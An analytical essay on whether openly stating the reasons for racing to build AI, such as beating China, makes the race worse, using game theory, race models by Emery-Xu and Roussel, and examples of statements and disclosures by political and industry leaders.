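# Whether openly stating the reasons for racing to build AI makes the race worse

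## Race reasoning and the argument for keeping it quiet

In an AI race, companies or governments hurry to build more capable artificial intelligence because each fears what will happen if another gets there first. American leaders most often name China as the rival. Hurrying leaves less time to make the systems safe. Some of the people racing concede this, and they commonly cite the rival as their reason for continuing. If hearing this explanation makes the rival hurry too, leaders would seem to have a reason to keep quiet, but the public would then lose a chance to judge whether the hurry made sense.

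Such explanations are easy to find. The Trump administration's *America's AI Action Plan*, released on July 23, 2025, opens with "America is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". A commentary on the plan, Carvao (2025), quotes a preamble in which President Trump wrote of "our global competitors" racing to exploit the technology. When a reporter asked Trump on September 13, 2026, whether the industry should slow down, he said that the United States was ahead of China and "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins", according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has argued for slower development but gives a similar reason for racing. "We must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", Amodei (2026) wrote in the November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part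 2*.

### What race reasoning contains

Race reasoning means the reasons a leader acts on when pressing ahead with AI to keep a rival from building it first. It has five parts: beliefs about the stakes, beliefs about who is ahead, intentions, conditions for slowing down, and a moral claim that racing is necessary. A leader can disclose any of these and withhold the rest.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the most extreme belief about the stakes the dominance doctrine. Its adherents expect AI systems to eventually do most AI research. Progress would then feed on itself, so a developer who reached that point with even a small lead would pull further ahead. The leader could use this growing lead to develop new weapons and defences and gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on all others and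 keep that position. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose essay series *Situational Awareness* the paper cites repeatedly, thought it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive". The doctrine also assumes that the winners will be able to control the AI they build, which many researchers doubt. Leaders can also want to win for much smaller reasons, such as export markets or ordinary military strength. Someone who expects AI to automate a great deal of work without upending the balance of power has far less reason to hurry.

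Two leaders could agree on every fact about the technology and still disagree about who is winning, because they could define a lead differently. Trump's remark in Ireland assumed an American lead. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks what such a lead consists of, since one country might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while the other has AI running in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. Bauschard adds that a lead on benchmarks might vanish with the next release.

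Intentions concern what the leader plans to do about it. A leader can try to stay ahead by building faster, holding the rival back, or both. Amodei wants to keep American restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and would use the resulting lead to slow down at home. A leader who says "We intend to win" could mean that plan or its opposite.

Short public statements most often omit the conditions for slowing down. Amodei's conditions are unusually explicit. As Bauschard reports them, companies in democracies can slow only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. With a nine-month lead, they could spend up to nine months on additional safety work, but with no lead they could spend none unless China slowed as well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the September essay that set out the plan, Amodei also called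 for coordinating with authoritarian governments as far as possible, with attention to how to verify compliance. In the November essay, he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. In his remarks in Ireland, Trump mentioned "guardrails" in passing but did not say when the United States would slow down.

The final claim is a moral one, that racing is necessary because every alternative is worse. In his September essay, Amodei described a dilemma in which a company that refuses to build AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or leaves the technology to authoritarian governments, while a company that rushes is reckless. This claim depends on the earlier ones, because racing isn't necessary if the stakes are modest, the rival is far behind, or the rival would accept a joint slowdown.

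These parts could affect a rival very differently. Hearing that the winner gains permanent supremacy gives a rival a motive to race, while hearing that the speaker would slow down under an agreement both sides could verify gives it a motive to negotiate. So there might be a good argument for keeping quiet about the stakes but not about the conditions for slowing down, which is easy to miss when everything is grouped together as "the reasons for racing."

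### Candid disclosure, race rhetoric and who is listening

Candid disclosure is a public statement of race reasoning that matches what the speaker believes and says in private. Race rhetoric is public talk of a race, whether or not the speaker believes it. Candid disclosure is therefore a kind of race rhetoric, though much race rhetoric may not be candid.

There are good reasons to suspect that people's stated reasons for racing differ from their actual ones, since talk of beating China is useful in Washington. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) gives examples from both parties and from industry. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, Ted Cruz, a Republican, said that America "has to beat China in the AI race", Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, said "we want to win against China", and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". Someone who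 wanted light regulation for purely commercial reasons would have said much the same. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, argues that AI companies adopted the language of national rivalry partly to win government support and avoid unwelcome rules. She calls this securitization, in which a speaker presents an issue as a threat to a nation's existence and, once the relevant audience accepts that, measures that were hard to justify before become acceptable.

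A claim can serve the speaker's interests and still be sincere. Werner herself finds in the early writings of Amodei and Altman a deep conviction that AI is a winner-take-all contest. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raises the same difficulty about Amodei's call for restraint, which came while his company, in Karpf's judgment, was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf grants that the concern might be genuine but does not think this settles who should set the pace. When conviction and interest favor the same position, an outsider has trouble telling which is motivating the speaker.

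AI leaders can also say less in public than they believe. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while expressing fear in private. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reproduces his posts. They suggest that these leaders can take a different tone in public than in private, but they are one person's account and describe fear of the technology, so they are not direct evidence of how executives speak about China.

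The distinction matters because much of the complaint about race talk concerns rhetoric in general, while the case for secrecy requires the harm to come from candour. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a review of ethical guidelines for AI, repeats a warning from a 2018 paper by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh that a narrative of an AI race carries its own risks, in addition to those of an actual race. Even if a leader's boasts about dominance make rivals hurry, a sober account of the same leader's reasons, including the conditions for slowing down, might not have that effect.

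A public statement about the AI race reaches at least five audiences, whatever the speaker intends: foreign governments, competing companies, citizens, regulators and the legislators who instruct them, and the speaker's own staff. Amodei's September essay reached most of them within a few days. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reported that Altman and Elon Musk, who runs a competing developer, publicly agreed with the call to slow down. The Speaker of the House of Representatives, Mike Johnson, proposed a meeting of industry leaders and said that America must not lose its edge over China. BNN Bloomberg's *China bristles at Anthropic CEO’s ‘fearmongering’ about its AI development* (2026) reported that a foreign ministry spokesman in Beijing answered a question about the essay by warning against "fearmongering". These reactions don't show that anyone sped up, but they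 do show that a speaker can't address one of these audiences separately from the others. A leader who publicly explains to American voters why the country is hurrying will also be heard in Beijing.

The audiences also want different things from the statement, so wording that suits one can alarm another. Staff may need to hear that the work is justified, and may otherwise leave, as Coxon did. Legislators need enough detail to write rules. A competing company will look for clues about timing and spending, and a foreign government will look for signs of hostile intent.

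### Why a plea of necessity calls for reasons

A leader who says "this is dangerous, but we have to" raises the problem of dirty hands, which is whether political leaders should sometimes violate deep moral constraints to achieve great goods or avoid disaster. The tradition goes back to Machiavelli, and the political theorist Michael Walzer gave the problem its modern name in 1973, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands*. Some philosophers deny that there is a problem, either because choosing the lesser evil is simply right or because some acts are wrong whatever the emergency. For those who accept it, a leader's plea of necessity has to meet a standard, and in his later work Walzer accepted such a plea only when the survival of the community was at stake. A leader who exposes the public to a risk of catastrophe to outrun a rival is making this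 kind of plea. Whether it succeeds depends on facts such as how bad a rival's victory would be and whether any other course was open, and people cannot check these if they do not know the leader's reasons. The sociologist Max Weber held that a politician who acts on an ethic of responsibility must "give an account of the foreseeable results" of the action. In a democracy, the people who bear the results, and in whose name the leader acts, have a strong claim to receive that account.

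Writers in this tradition disagree about openness. Machiavelli advised the prince to learn how not to be good while still appearing virtuous, which means hiding what he does. The philosopher Bernard Williams, however, counted concealment and misleading statements among the disagreeable things politicians find themselves doing. If he was right, a leader who races and then hides the reasons must justify both acts, and the need to race does not automatically justify the hiding.

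### The argument in four premises

The argument for secrecy can grant that the public has this claim. It holds that honouring the claim costs too much.

1. A competitor who learns that another is set on winning speeds up.
2. An open statement of race reasoning gives rivals that knowledge in a form they believe.
3. Silence would alarm rivals less.
4. The resulting harm outweighs what citizens lose by not knowing the reasons.

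Therefore leaders may hide their race reasoning.

Critics of race talk often accept something close to the opening premise but draw a different lesson. Werner thinks the language of competition is a self-fulfilling prophecy, and she wants governments to cooperate instead. Under the argument for secrecy, leaders would keep racing but stop explaining why. If one of that argument's premises fails, leaders lose this excuse for silence, though they may have others, such as protecting technical designs from theft.

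A competitor that hears the reasons for racing might not speed up. A developer already using every chip it can buy cannot respond to a speech by using more. A competitor far behind might give up, and one that believed the leader would reciprocate might slow down. Werner writes that China, if it accepted that falling behind meant permanent subjugation, might try to catch up, or might try to stop everyone's progress by disrupting the production of advanced chips. Such sabotage would contradict the premise that competitors speed up, but it would increase the danger. The warnings so far are mostly conditional. For instance, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) claims that China may feel compelled to race if the narrative takes hold, even if it is not racing now. That is a prediction about how a government would reason, and evidence about how competitors behave could overturn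 it.

The premise about open statements can fail in two ways. Rivals might already know what the statement tells them, having watched the data centres go up and the export controls come in. Or they might not believe it, since such statements are easy to make and this one is good for the speaker's business. Actions also make the message less clear. The same 2026 paper points out that Washington has let Nvidia's H200 chips go to China under certain conditions, which is hard to reconcile with an all-out race. And Amodei concedes that being the leading company "also accelerates the field", a pressure on competitors that would remain even if he never mentioned China again.

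If a government stops giving its reasons for building AI, its rivals will still see it building. If they then assume the worst explanation they can think of, silence will alarm them more than candour would have. They also won't hear the conditions under which the leader would slow down. Secrets can also leak. One of Coxon's posts had 172 million views by Mok's count, and a rival who learns from a departing employee what the leaders had been hiding may well trust their next assurance less.

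The last premise weighs the harm of stating the reasons openly against what citizens lose if they are kept secret. This is easy to get wrong because the danger of an AI race is so large that almost anything looks small beside it. The relevant harm is only the extra danger that an open statement adds to a race already under way. Under secrecy, citizens cannot correct a mistaken belief about who is ahead, object that the stakes are overblown, or tell a strategic judgment from a commercial one. The premise would be false if those errors were likely and harmful enough, since a country racing for bad reasons would have lost its best chance of finding out. It would also be false if some arrangement short of full secrecy avoided most of the harm. The political theorist Dennis Thompson's proposal of second-order publicity, openness about the decision to keep a secret, is meant to provide such an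 arrangement. There is also a possible conflict of interest, because the leader deciding whether the public can safely hear the reasons is the person those reasons might embarrass.

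## When learning about a rival makes a competitor speed up

The argument for secrecy assumes that a competitor speeds up when it learns that another is set on winning. This assumption rests on the security dilemma, an old idea in the study of war. No higher authority protects governments from one another, so each protects itself, and doing so tends to make others less safe. If a country builds missiles purely for defence, its neighbour has a reason to build some too, which gives the first country a reason to build more. A government that trains powerful AI only because it fears a rival's AI can start the same cycle, because the rival can see its data centres but can't tell why it built them.

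In *Cooperation under the security dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that countries are more likely to cooperate when being exploited does little harm, exploiting others brings little gain, both sides do well from cooperation and badly from conflict, and each side expects the other to cooperate. It also helps if defence has the advantage over attack and if countries can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. That distinction is hard to make with AI, because a model that finds flaws in software can help its owner fix them or break into someone else's systems. A leader's public explanation for racing doesn't affect most of these conditions, but it can change what the rival expects the leader to do, and perhaps what the rival thinks is at stake.

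### Spirals of fear and failures of deterrence

Jervis also described two ways governments misread each other and end up at war. In the spiral model, each side exaggerates the other's hostility. A threat meant to make the other side back down frightens it into arming, which looks like proof that it was hostile all along. In the deterrence model, an aggressor underestimates how willing others are to fight, takes their concessions for weakness and pushes further. Reading notes on adambrown.info link the spiral to the First World War and the failure of deterrence to the Second. According to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a government in both models wrongly expects its policy to make the other side comply. The remedies are opposite, though, because reassurance ends a spiral but encourages an aggressor, while a show of resolve deters an aggressor but worsens a spiral.

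The idea that openly stating the reasons for racing to build AI makes the race worse relies on the spiral model, in which each side's efforts to protect itself alarm the other and provoke a response. Someone who instead sees the rival as an opportunist probing for weakness would expect a statement like "We intend to win" to discourage it.

Even where there is a spiral, candour might not drive it. Another set of MIT OpenCourseWare notes reserves the term "spiral" for conflicts that feed on misperception, and separates these from "tragic" spirals, which come from real competition for security. A full explanation can clear up a misunderstanding, but it won't calm two governments that each really need to be first.

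### One statement in three games

A small example shows how much the rival's response depends on its preferences. Suppose a leader and a rival can each race or hold back, and the rival thinks there is a 0.75 chance that the leader will hold back. The leader then explains publicly that it is pressing ahead because it cannot let the rival win. Assume for now that the rival believes this and lowers its estimate to 0.4.

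The table gives the rival's payoffs in three standard games, followed by what it can expect from each choice before and after the statement.

| Game | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race | Hold back or race, at 0.75 | Hold back or race, at 0.4 | Effect of the statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3.00 or 2.75 | 1.60 or 2.40 | Rival starts racing |
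| Prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 3.00 or 4.25 | 1.60 or 3.20 | None: rival races anyway |
| Chicken | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 3.25 or 3.75 | 2.20 or 2.00 | Rival gives way |

The stag hunt is named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together but are each tempted to chase a hare instead. Here the rival most wants both sides to hold back. Before the statement, it sees a 0.75 chance that the leader will hold back, so holding back is worth 4 × 0.75 = 3 and racing is worth 3 × 0.75 + 2 × 0.25 = 2.75. The rival therefore holds back. If the statement lowers that chance to 0.4, holding back is worth 1.6 and racing is worth 2.4, so the rival races. If the leader has the same preferences, both now get 2 instead of 4, and the statement has started a race that neither wanted.

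In the prisoner's dilemma, racing pays more whatever the leader does. The rival was going to race already, so silence would have prevented nothing.

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and the worst outcome is that neither swerves. The rival had planned to race because it expected the leader to swerve. Once it thinks the leader probably won't, it does better by holding back.

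These results reverse if the leader reassures the rival. A statement that raised the rival's estimate of the chance that the leader will hold back from 0.4 to 0.75, perhaps by giving credible conditions for slowing down, would make the rival stop racing in the stag hunt but start racing in chicken. Jervis's two models give the same two results.

Even in the stag hunt, a statement makes the rival start racing only if it pushes the rival's confidence that the other side will hold back below a threshold, which is two-thirds with these payoffs. A fall from 0.75 to 0.7 would change nothing, and a rival that started at 0.5 was already racing. The premise therefore requires a rival that prefers joint restraint and still expects it, but is unsure enough that one statement could change its mind. Leaders who say their rivals are determined to dominate the world are usually not describing a rival like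 this.

### What would tell us which game it is

A developer that would rather hold back together with its rival than win alone is in a stag hunt. If it would rather win alone, it is in a game of chicken when a race between the two would be worse for it than being left behind, and in a prisoner's dilemma otherwise.

For AI, the value of winning alone depends on how large the lead becomes, how long it lasts and whether the winner can control what it has built. How bad it is to be left behind depends on what the winner does with its lead. The loser might still get cheap medicines and good software, or it might have to obey the winner. How bad it is for both to race depends on how much danger a second hurried developer adds to the danger from the first.

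Governments act on their own views of these facts, and those views differ. The dominance doctrine holds that the first to automate AI research will gain a permanent lead. Anyone who accepts it values winning alone very highly and sees falling behind as close to ruin, which are the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. Other writers, including Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, think a race is so likely to end in war or loss of control that the situation is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma.

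For people who hold the dominance doctrine, keeping quiet about it helps only if their rival doesn't already share it. A rival that shares it is already racing, so candour does no harm, but one that doesn't could learn it from them. If a rival in the stag hunt comes to believe that winning alone is worth 5 rather than 3, it is now in a prisoner's dilemma and will race even if it is certain that the leader will hold back. A statement about the stakes can therefore do more damage than a statement about intentions, because it can change which game the rival is playing.

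### How knowing a rival's capability affects safety

In the three games, developers can only race or hold back. Real developers can also race harder, mostly by spending less time on safety. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models that choice.

Two states compete to build a powerful and dangerous technology. Each has a capability *x*, set by such things as its wealth and military spending, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum μ. Each chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a state down, so its performance *k* in the race is what remains:

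*k* = *x* − *s*

The winner uses the technology, which works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise there is a disaster that hits both states equally. A state gets 1 if it wins and the technology works, 1 − η if the rival wins and the technology works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Enmity, η, is how much less a state gets when this particular rival wins safely than when it wins safely itself. When η is 1, a state regards the rival's safe victory as no better than a disaster.

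Better performance improves a state's chances without guaranteeing victory. If it leads by *d* in performance,

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e^(−*m* × *d*))

where *m* is decisiveness. Take a lead of 0.2. When *m* is 1, the leader wins with probability 0.55, barely better than a coin toss. When *m* is 10, the same lead gives it 0.88.

Decisiveness determines whether a state gains by cutting safety. Suppose two equally capable states both start at full safety, and enmity is 0.9. Each has an even chance of winning and getting 1 or losing and getting 0.1, so its expected payoff is 0.55. If one state cuts its safety to 0.8 to gain a lead of 0.2, its expected payoff falls to about 0.48 when decisiveness is 1 but rises to about 0.72 when decisiveness is 10. In the second case, the other state has the same incentive, so both end up cutting safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more decisive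 races are more dangerous across most of the model's range.

They then vary what the states know. In one version, neither state knows its own capability or its rival's. In another, which they call private information, each state knows only its own. In the last, both capabilities are public.

When each state knows only its own capability, more capable states are more cautious because they will probably win anyway. The danger comes from weak states, which take risks to catch up with a rival whose capability they don't know. When capabilities are public, caution depends instead on the gap between the states. In the extreme case where the better performer always wins, the leader's safety level equals the capability gap divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 0.9, a gap of 0.9 lets the leader be completely safe. A gap of 0.45 lowers its safety to 0.5, and a gap of 0.1 lowers it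 to 0.11, which means a disaster about nine times in ten.

Publishing capabilities can make a race safer or more dangerous. States that learn they are far apart take fewer risks, since the laggard gains little by gambling and the leader has room to be careful, but states that learn they are closely matched cut safety drastically. In the main simulation, with μ at 1.44 and η at 0.9, public information is safer than private information when decisiveness is below about 6 and riskier when it is above. As decisiveness falls, luck matters more, and a narrow lead is no longer worth a large sacrifice of safety. The closely matched states that cause the danger under public information therefore quickly become more careful, while states under private information adjust much more slowly. The race is always at least as safe when states don't know even their own capabilities as when each knows only its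 own, though a real developer can't choose not to know its own.

This revises a well-known earlier result. *Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2016) found that when enmity is high, teams that know each other's capabilities run a greater risk of disaster than teams that know only their own. Its model allows any number of teams, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes capability in that model as how quickly a team could develop the technology if it took no precautions. Cutting safety raises a team's chance of winning but encourages the others to cut it too. The team with the highest performance always wins, which Emery-Xu and colleagues recover as the limiting case of infinite decisiveness. Their result shows that public information need not increase the risk of disaster in a race where luck matters more.

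It is hard to say whether AI falls above or below the threshold. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low in a new field and high when developers are improving a technology they already understand. Frontier AI now looks more like the second case, because companies can partly forecast how strong a model will be from its pretraining loss, a measure of how well it predicts text before later training turns it into an assistant. But these forecasts miss a lot. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, relays figures for three OpenAI models with almost identical loss, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, which scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on the same index of capability. A fourth, GPT-4.5, had a lower loss than any of them but scored only 137. A developer with the lowest loss could therefore easily have been behind on capability. Emery-Xu and colleagues also say that decisiveness is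 difficult to quantify, and their threshold of 6 depends on the values they chose for μ and η, so it can't be used to classify real races.

One extension of the model assumes that the loser also runs dangerous tests, rather than leaving the technology to the winner. Each state then benefits less from its own caution and invests less in it. This version fits AI better than the basic one because several AI companies already deploy powerful systems at once, so the danger doesn't depend only on who comes first.

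### What carries over from capabilities to intentions

The states in the model may be unsure how capable the other is, but they know what it wants. Enmity and decisiveness are common knowledge, meaning that both states know them, know that the other knows them, and so on. If one state announced that it intended to win, the other would learn nothing. The model therefore doesn't directly address stated reasons for racing, and a leader can't cite it, or Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's, as proof that stating intentions is dangerous.

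The results above can apply to some parts of race reasoning, such as beliefs about who is ahead, which are beliefs about capability. They apply if the leader's statement gives the rival good information about capability. Saying "We are far ahead" might then slow a race, while saying "they are right behind us" might speed it up.

Beliefs about the stakes correspond to enmity and decisiveness. Suppose again that the better performer always wins, and that the gap in capability is 0.3. When enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6 and the laggard 0.3. When enmity is 0.9, these fall to about 0.33 and 0.03. A leader who persuades a rival that defeat means subjugation is therefore pushing it towards the lower safety levels. Emery-Xu and colleagues also suggest, as a question for later work, that a state might cut corners on safety just because it thinks its *rival* believes the race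 is decisive. If so, a leader who says that a few months' lead will settle everything could alarm even a government that doesn't believe it.

The model has one round and no agreements, so it can't represent the conditions under which a leader would slow down. According to the paper, where agreements are possible, information can let states make their behaviour depend on each other's and leave both better off. That would be a reason to publish the conditions for slowing down.

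### Anthropic corrects an estimate

Anthropic recently gave an example of disclosure about capabilities. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published his company's pretraining loss over time and proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on it. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded on December 4 with Anthropic's own curve. The same day, another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, said that outsiders had overestimated how much computing Anthropic used, and that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Faisal reports that Kaplan's post also contains this claim. According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, McCandlish accepted that publishing this had a competitive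 downside but thought the issue important enough to justify it.

Emery-Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which a competitor that overestimates its rival invests too much in catching up and takes more risk than it would if it knew the truth. A company that had based its budget on the old estimates of Anthropic's computing might now decide it could spend less. In the comments on backslashN's *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, the outside observer Vladimir Nesov has already tentatively halved an estimate of the computing behind some of the Claude Opus 4 models, from the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips to about 25,000.

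It is less clear whether the correction calms anyone. If Anthropic built the same models with less computing, then its methods are better than outsiders had assumed, and a rival has no reason to think Anthropic less capable. The rival also learns that frontier models take less computing to train than it thought. The thread's author, backslashN, worried that this would undermine agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters of chips, and another commenter inferred that covert projects would be easier. If a laggard learns that it can catch up with less computing, it also learns that the gap is smaller, which is the dangerous thing to learn in a decisive race.

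*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from another Chinese outlet, 机器之心, featured three unreleased internal models in its headline, dating from August, September and November. The November model scored well above the best model Anthropic had released. A reader in Beijing could conclude from the same disclosure that Anthropic had less computing power than expected and that it was further ahead. It is too soon to know whether any competitor has changed its plans.

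Companies also keep secrets to protect know-how, because a competitor that learns a better training method can go faster whether or not it feels threatened. For example, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) records that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, in order to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". A leader can explain why it is racing without revealing any methods, so protecting know-how is not a reason to hide that explanation.

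### When stopping is in a state's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, May 2026) comes closer to the question of intentions. It models when a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds humans at virtually all economically relevant work, would serve each state's own interest. A frontrunner and a laggard each choose whether to race or pause. If a state races and wins, there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. Pausing removes that risk but slows the state down, though it might still win. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the size of the winner's advantage. The harm from catastrophe is *C*, which can be much greater than 1. In the older models, a disaster was at worst as bad as losing to a hated rival.

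The model also includes technological uncertainty, σ, which acts in the equations as the inverse of decisiveness, so a σ of 0.1 corresponds to a decisiveness of 10.

Roussel and colleagues find four possible "worlds". Both states pause in Safe Harmony and race in Preemption. In Trust, each prefers a joint pause but will race if it expects the other to, as in the stag hunt. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses because it will probably win safely, while the laggard races because that is its best chance.

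Their formulas imply that persuasion can change the outcome in only a narrow range of cases. Suppose two states are equally capable, σ is 0.1 and the winner takes everything. If they consider catastrophe less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, both race. Above about 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does. Between those values they are in Trust, where the outcome depends on what each expects of the other. That middle range shrinks as one state pulls ahead, and disappears once its lead in capability exceeds about 0.13. With a lead of 0.2, ratios between about 1.4 and 3.6 put the two states in Subversion, where the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races regardless. Outside Trust only one outcome is stable, so a state that knew the payoffs could predict the other's choice without any announcement. The premise that hearing of a rival's determination makes a competitor speed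 up is therefore most plausible in this model when the two are close in capability and both are frightened of the technology.

Statements about the stakes have broader effects. Suppose the two equally capable states put the winner's advantage at 0.7 and the harm from catastrophe at 1.2. They can sustain a joint pause because the harm exceeds the threshold, which is about 0.8 at that advantage. If a speech convinces the rival that the winner takes everything, the threshold rises to about 1.6, and the rival will race even if the leader pauses. If the speech also convinces the rival that the harm from losing control is 2 rather than 1.2, the rival will again pause if the leader does.

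A candid account of why a leader is racing often expresses both ambition to win and fear of the technology. Amodei's essays, for instance, warn that authoritarian states might build AI first and that nobody may be able to build it safely. Which warning a rival takes more seriously could matter more than whether the leader speaks at all. This suggests that the worst combination is stating the ambition and hiding the fear, as short political statements tend to do.

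None of the four worlds is a game of chicken, so the model gives little reason to expect that a show of determination would make a rival yield. Chicken requires a second racer to make things much worse, but in the model only the winner's safety counts. With equal capabilities and the values above, a state that joins a race instead of pausing raises the chance of catastrophe from about 12 percent to 15 percent and its own chance of winning from about 18 percent to 50 percent. A second racer might make things much worse if the loser's systems were dangerous too.

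Roussel and colleagues leave two relevant complications for later work. The first is uncertainty about the capability gap. Following Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, they conjecture that more uncertainty would make a moratorium stable in more cases, but the crossover that Emery-Xu and colleagues found is a reason to doubt this when decisiveness is low. The second is what each state believes about the other's fear of catastrophe, which a candid statement would be most likely to change. Roussel and colleagues argue that this fear is growing, but their evidence is mostly open letters, American opinion polls, a Biden administration order and international summits, from which we can infer little about how the Chinese leadership would respond to an American explanation.

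### People in an experimental race

These models also assume that the players calculate correctly. To observe how people behave, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, put 338 participants into two-player races. In each round, a participant chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. Unsafe choices raised the risk that a participant who won or tied would suffer a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round.

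The researchers had planned to test whether a higher maximum risk made people more careful, and found no difference between the groups with maximum risks of 60 and 90 percent. Participants' general appetite for risk didn't predict their choices either, but their opponents' moves did. In one of the two fullest regressions, an unsafe move by the opponent multiplied the odds that the participant would make an unsafe move in the next round by about 1.9. Participants who were behind also tended to take more risks than those who were ahead, although this effect was statistically significant in only one of those regressions.

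These findings are weak evidence about governments because they came from exploratory analysis after the planned tests had failed, and because the players were individuals with small stakes. They fit the premise better than a prisoner's dilemma would, since many participants seem to have been willing to be careful as long as their opponent was. But participants reacted to moves that had already put their opponent further along the track, and they never had to interpret an opponent's explanation.

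## Whether rivals learn anything from an open statement

The second premise in the argument for secrecy is that when a leader openly states its reasons for racing, a rival learns that the leader is set on winning and believes it.

### What rivals can see for themselves

American companies can't hide how much they are building. According to *AI and Grand Strategy*, a January 2026 essay from the Washington think tank CSIS, in 2025 Amazon invested $100 billion in AI infrastructure, Google $85 billion and Meta $72 billion. A foreign government can tell from these figures that the companies are in a hurry, but not why, because a company that only wanted to sell advertising and cloud services might have spent just as much.

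Export controls reveal more about motive. The Biden administration introduced its first wave of semiconductor controls a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 (Williams 2025, *Winning the Defining Contest*). These controls reduce American chipmakers' sales, so a government that cared only about its companies' profits would have no reason to impose them. Beijing therefore had good evidence, even before ChatGPT's release, that Washington wanted to hold it back.

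Contracts and hiring also link the companies to the US government. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million. Anthropic's head of national security policy, Tarun Chhabra, previously coordinated the Biden administration's strategies for technology competition with China, according to the introduction to the Freeman Spogli Institute podcast episode *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*.

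Americans can learn what China wants in much the same way. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul went through thousands of requests for proposals that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2023 and 2024. They could work out which AI tools the PLA wanted without an explanation from any Chinese leader. These included systems to support commanders' decisions and algorithms to combine data from different sensors.

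Rivals also draw conclusions that nobody has stated. In 2016, Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. Kania (2017), in *AlphaGo and Beyond*, reported that China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) held high-level seminars about the match, and that its strategists thought AlphaGo's win showed AI could take on a large role in command decisions. Xiao later used more than 11,000 Chinese military publications, in *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI*, to estimate how much the PLA would have written about military AI without AlphaGo, and found that it had written significantly more. Xiao calls the match a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, quote Xiao's finding that Chinese military researchers viewed private firms' capabilities "as an extension of state capabilities".

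Articles are much easier to produce than weapons, so the increase is better evidence of attention than of a faster military programme. But a foreign military did study a company's win at a board game as a sign of American power, and keeping quiet about motives would not have prevented that. Patell and Guest use the case to warn that adversaries may see close ties between American companies and the government where there are few. An explanation could correct that mistake, but only if the adversary believed it.

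### Why old news can still matter

A statement can change what a rival does even if it contains nothing new, because it can turn a suspicion into common knowledge. Suppose the American and Chinese governments each suspect the other of racing, but neither has said so. An American official might think that Beijing sees America's new data centres as ordinary business and will stay calm, so the United States needn't hurry on China's account. Then the president says on television that the country is racing to beat China. The official now knows that Beijing has heard this, expects Beijing to speed up, and wants to speed up first. Officials in Beijing can work that out too. Neither government has learned anything new about the other's programme, but each now expects the other to race harder. In a stag hunt, where each would hold back only if it expected the other to, this could be enough to start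 a race.

Common knowledge can also help rivals stop racing. Each government will pause only if it is confident that the other will too, and the other's decision depends partly on its own confidence in the first. Private hints are bad at producing this mutual confidence. If both governments would rather pause, a public announcement could give them the confidence to do so.

But repeating what is already common knowledge adds very little. The US government stated its view in *America's AI Action Plan*, and Trump has since repeated it. If a president stopped talking about winning now, the earlier ambiguity would not return.

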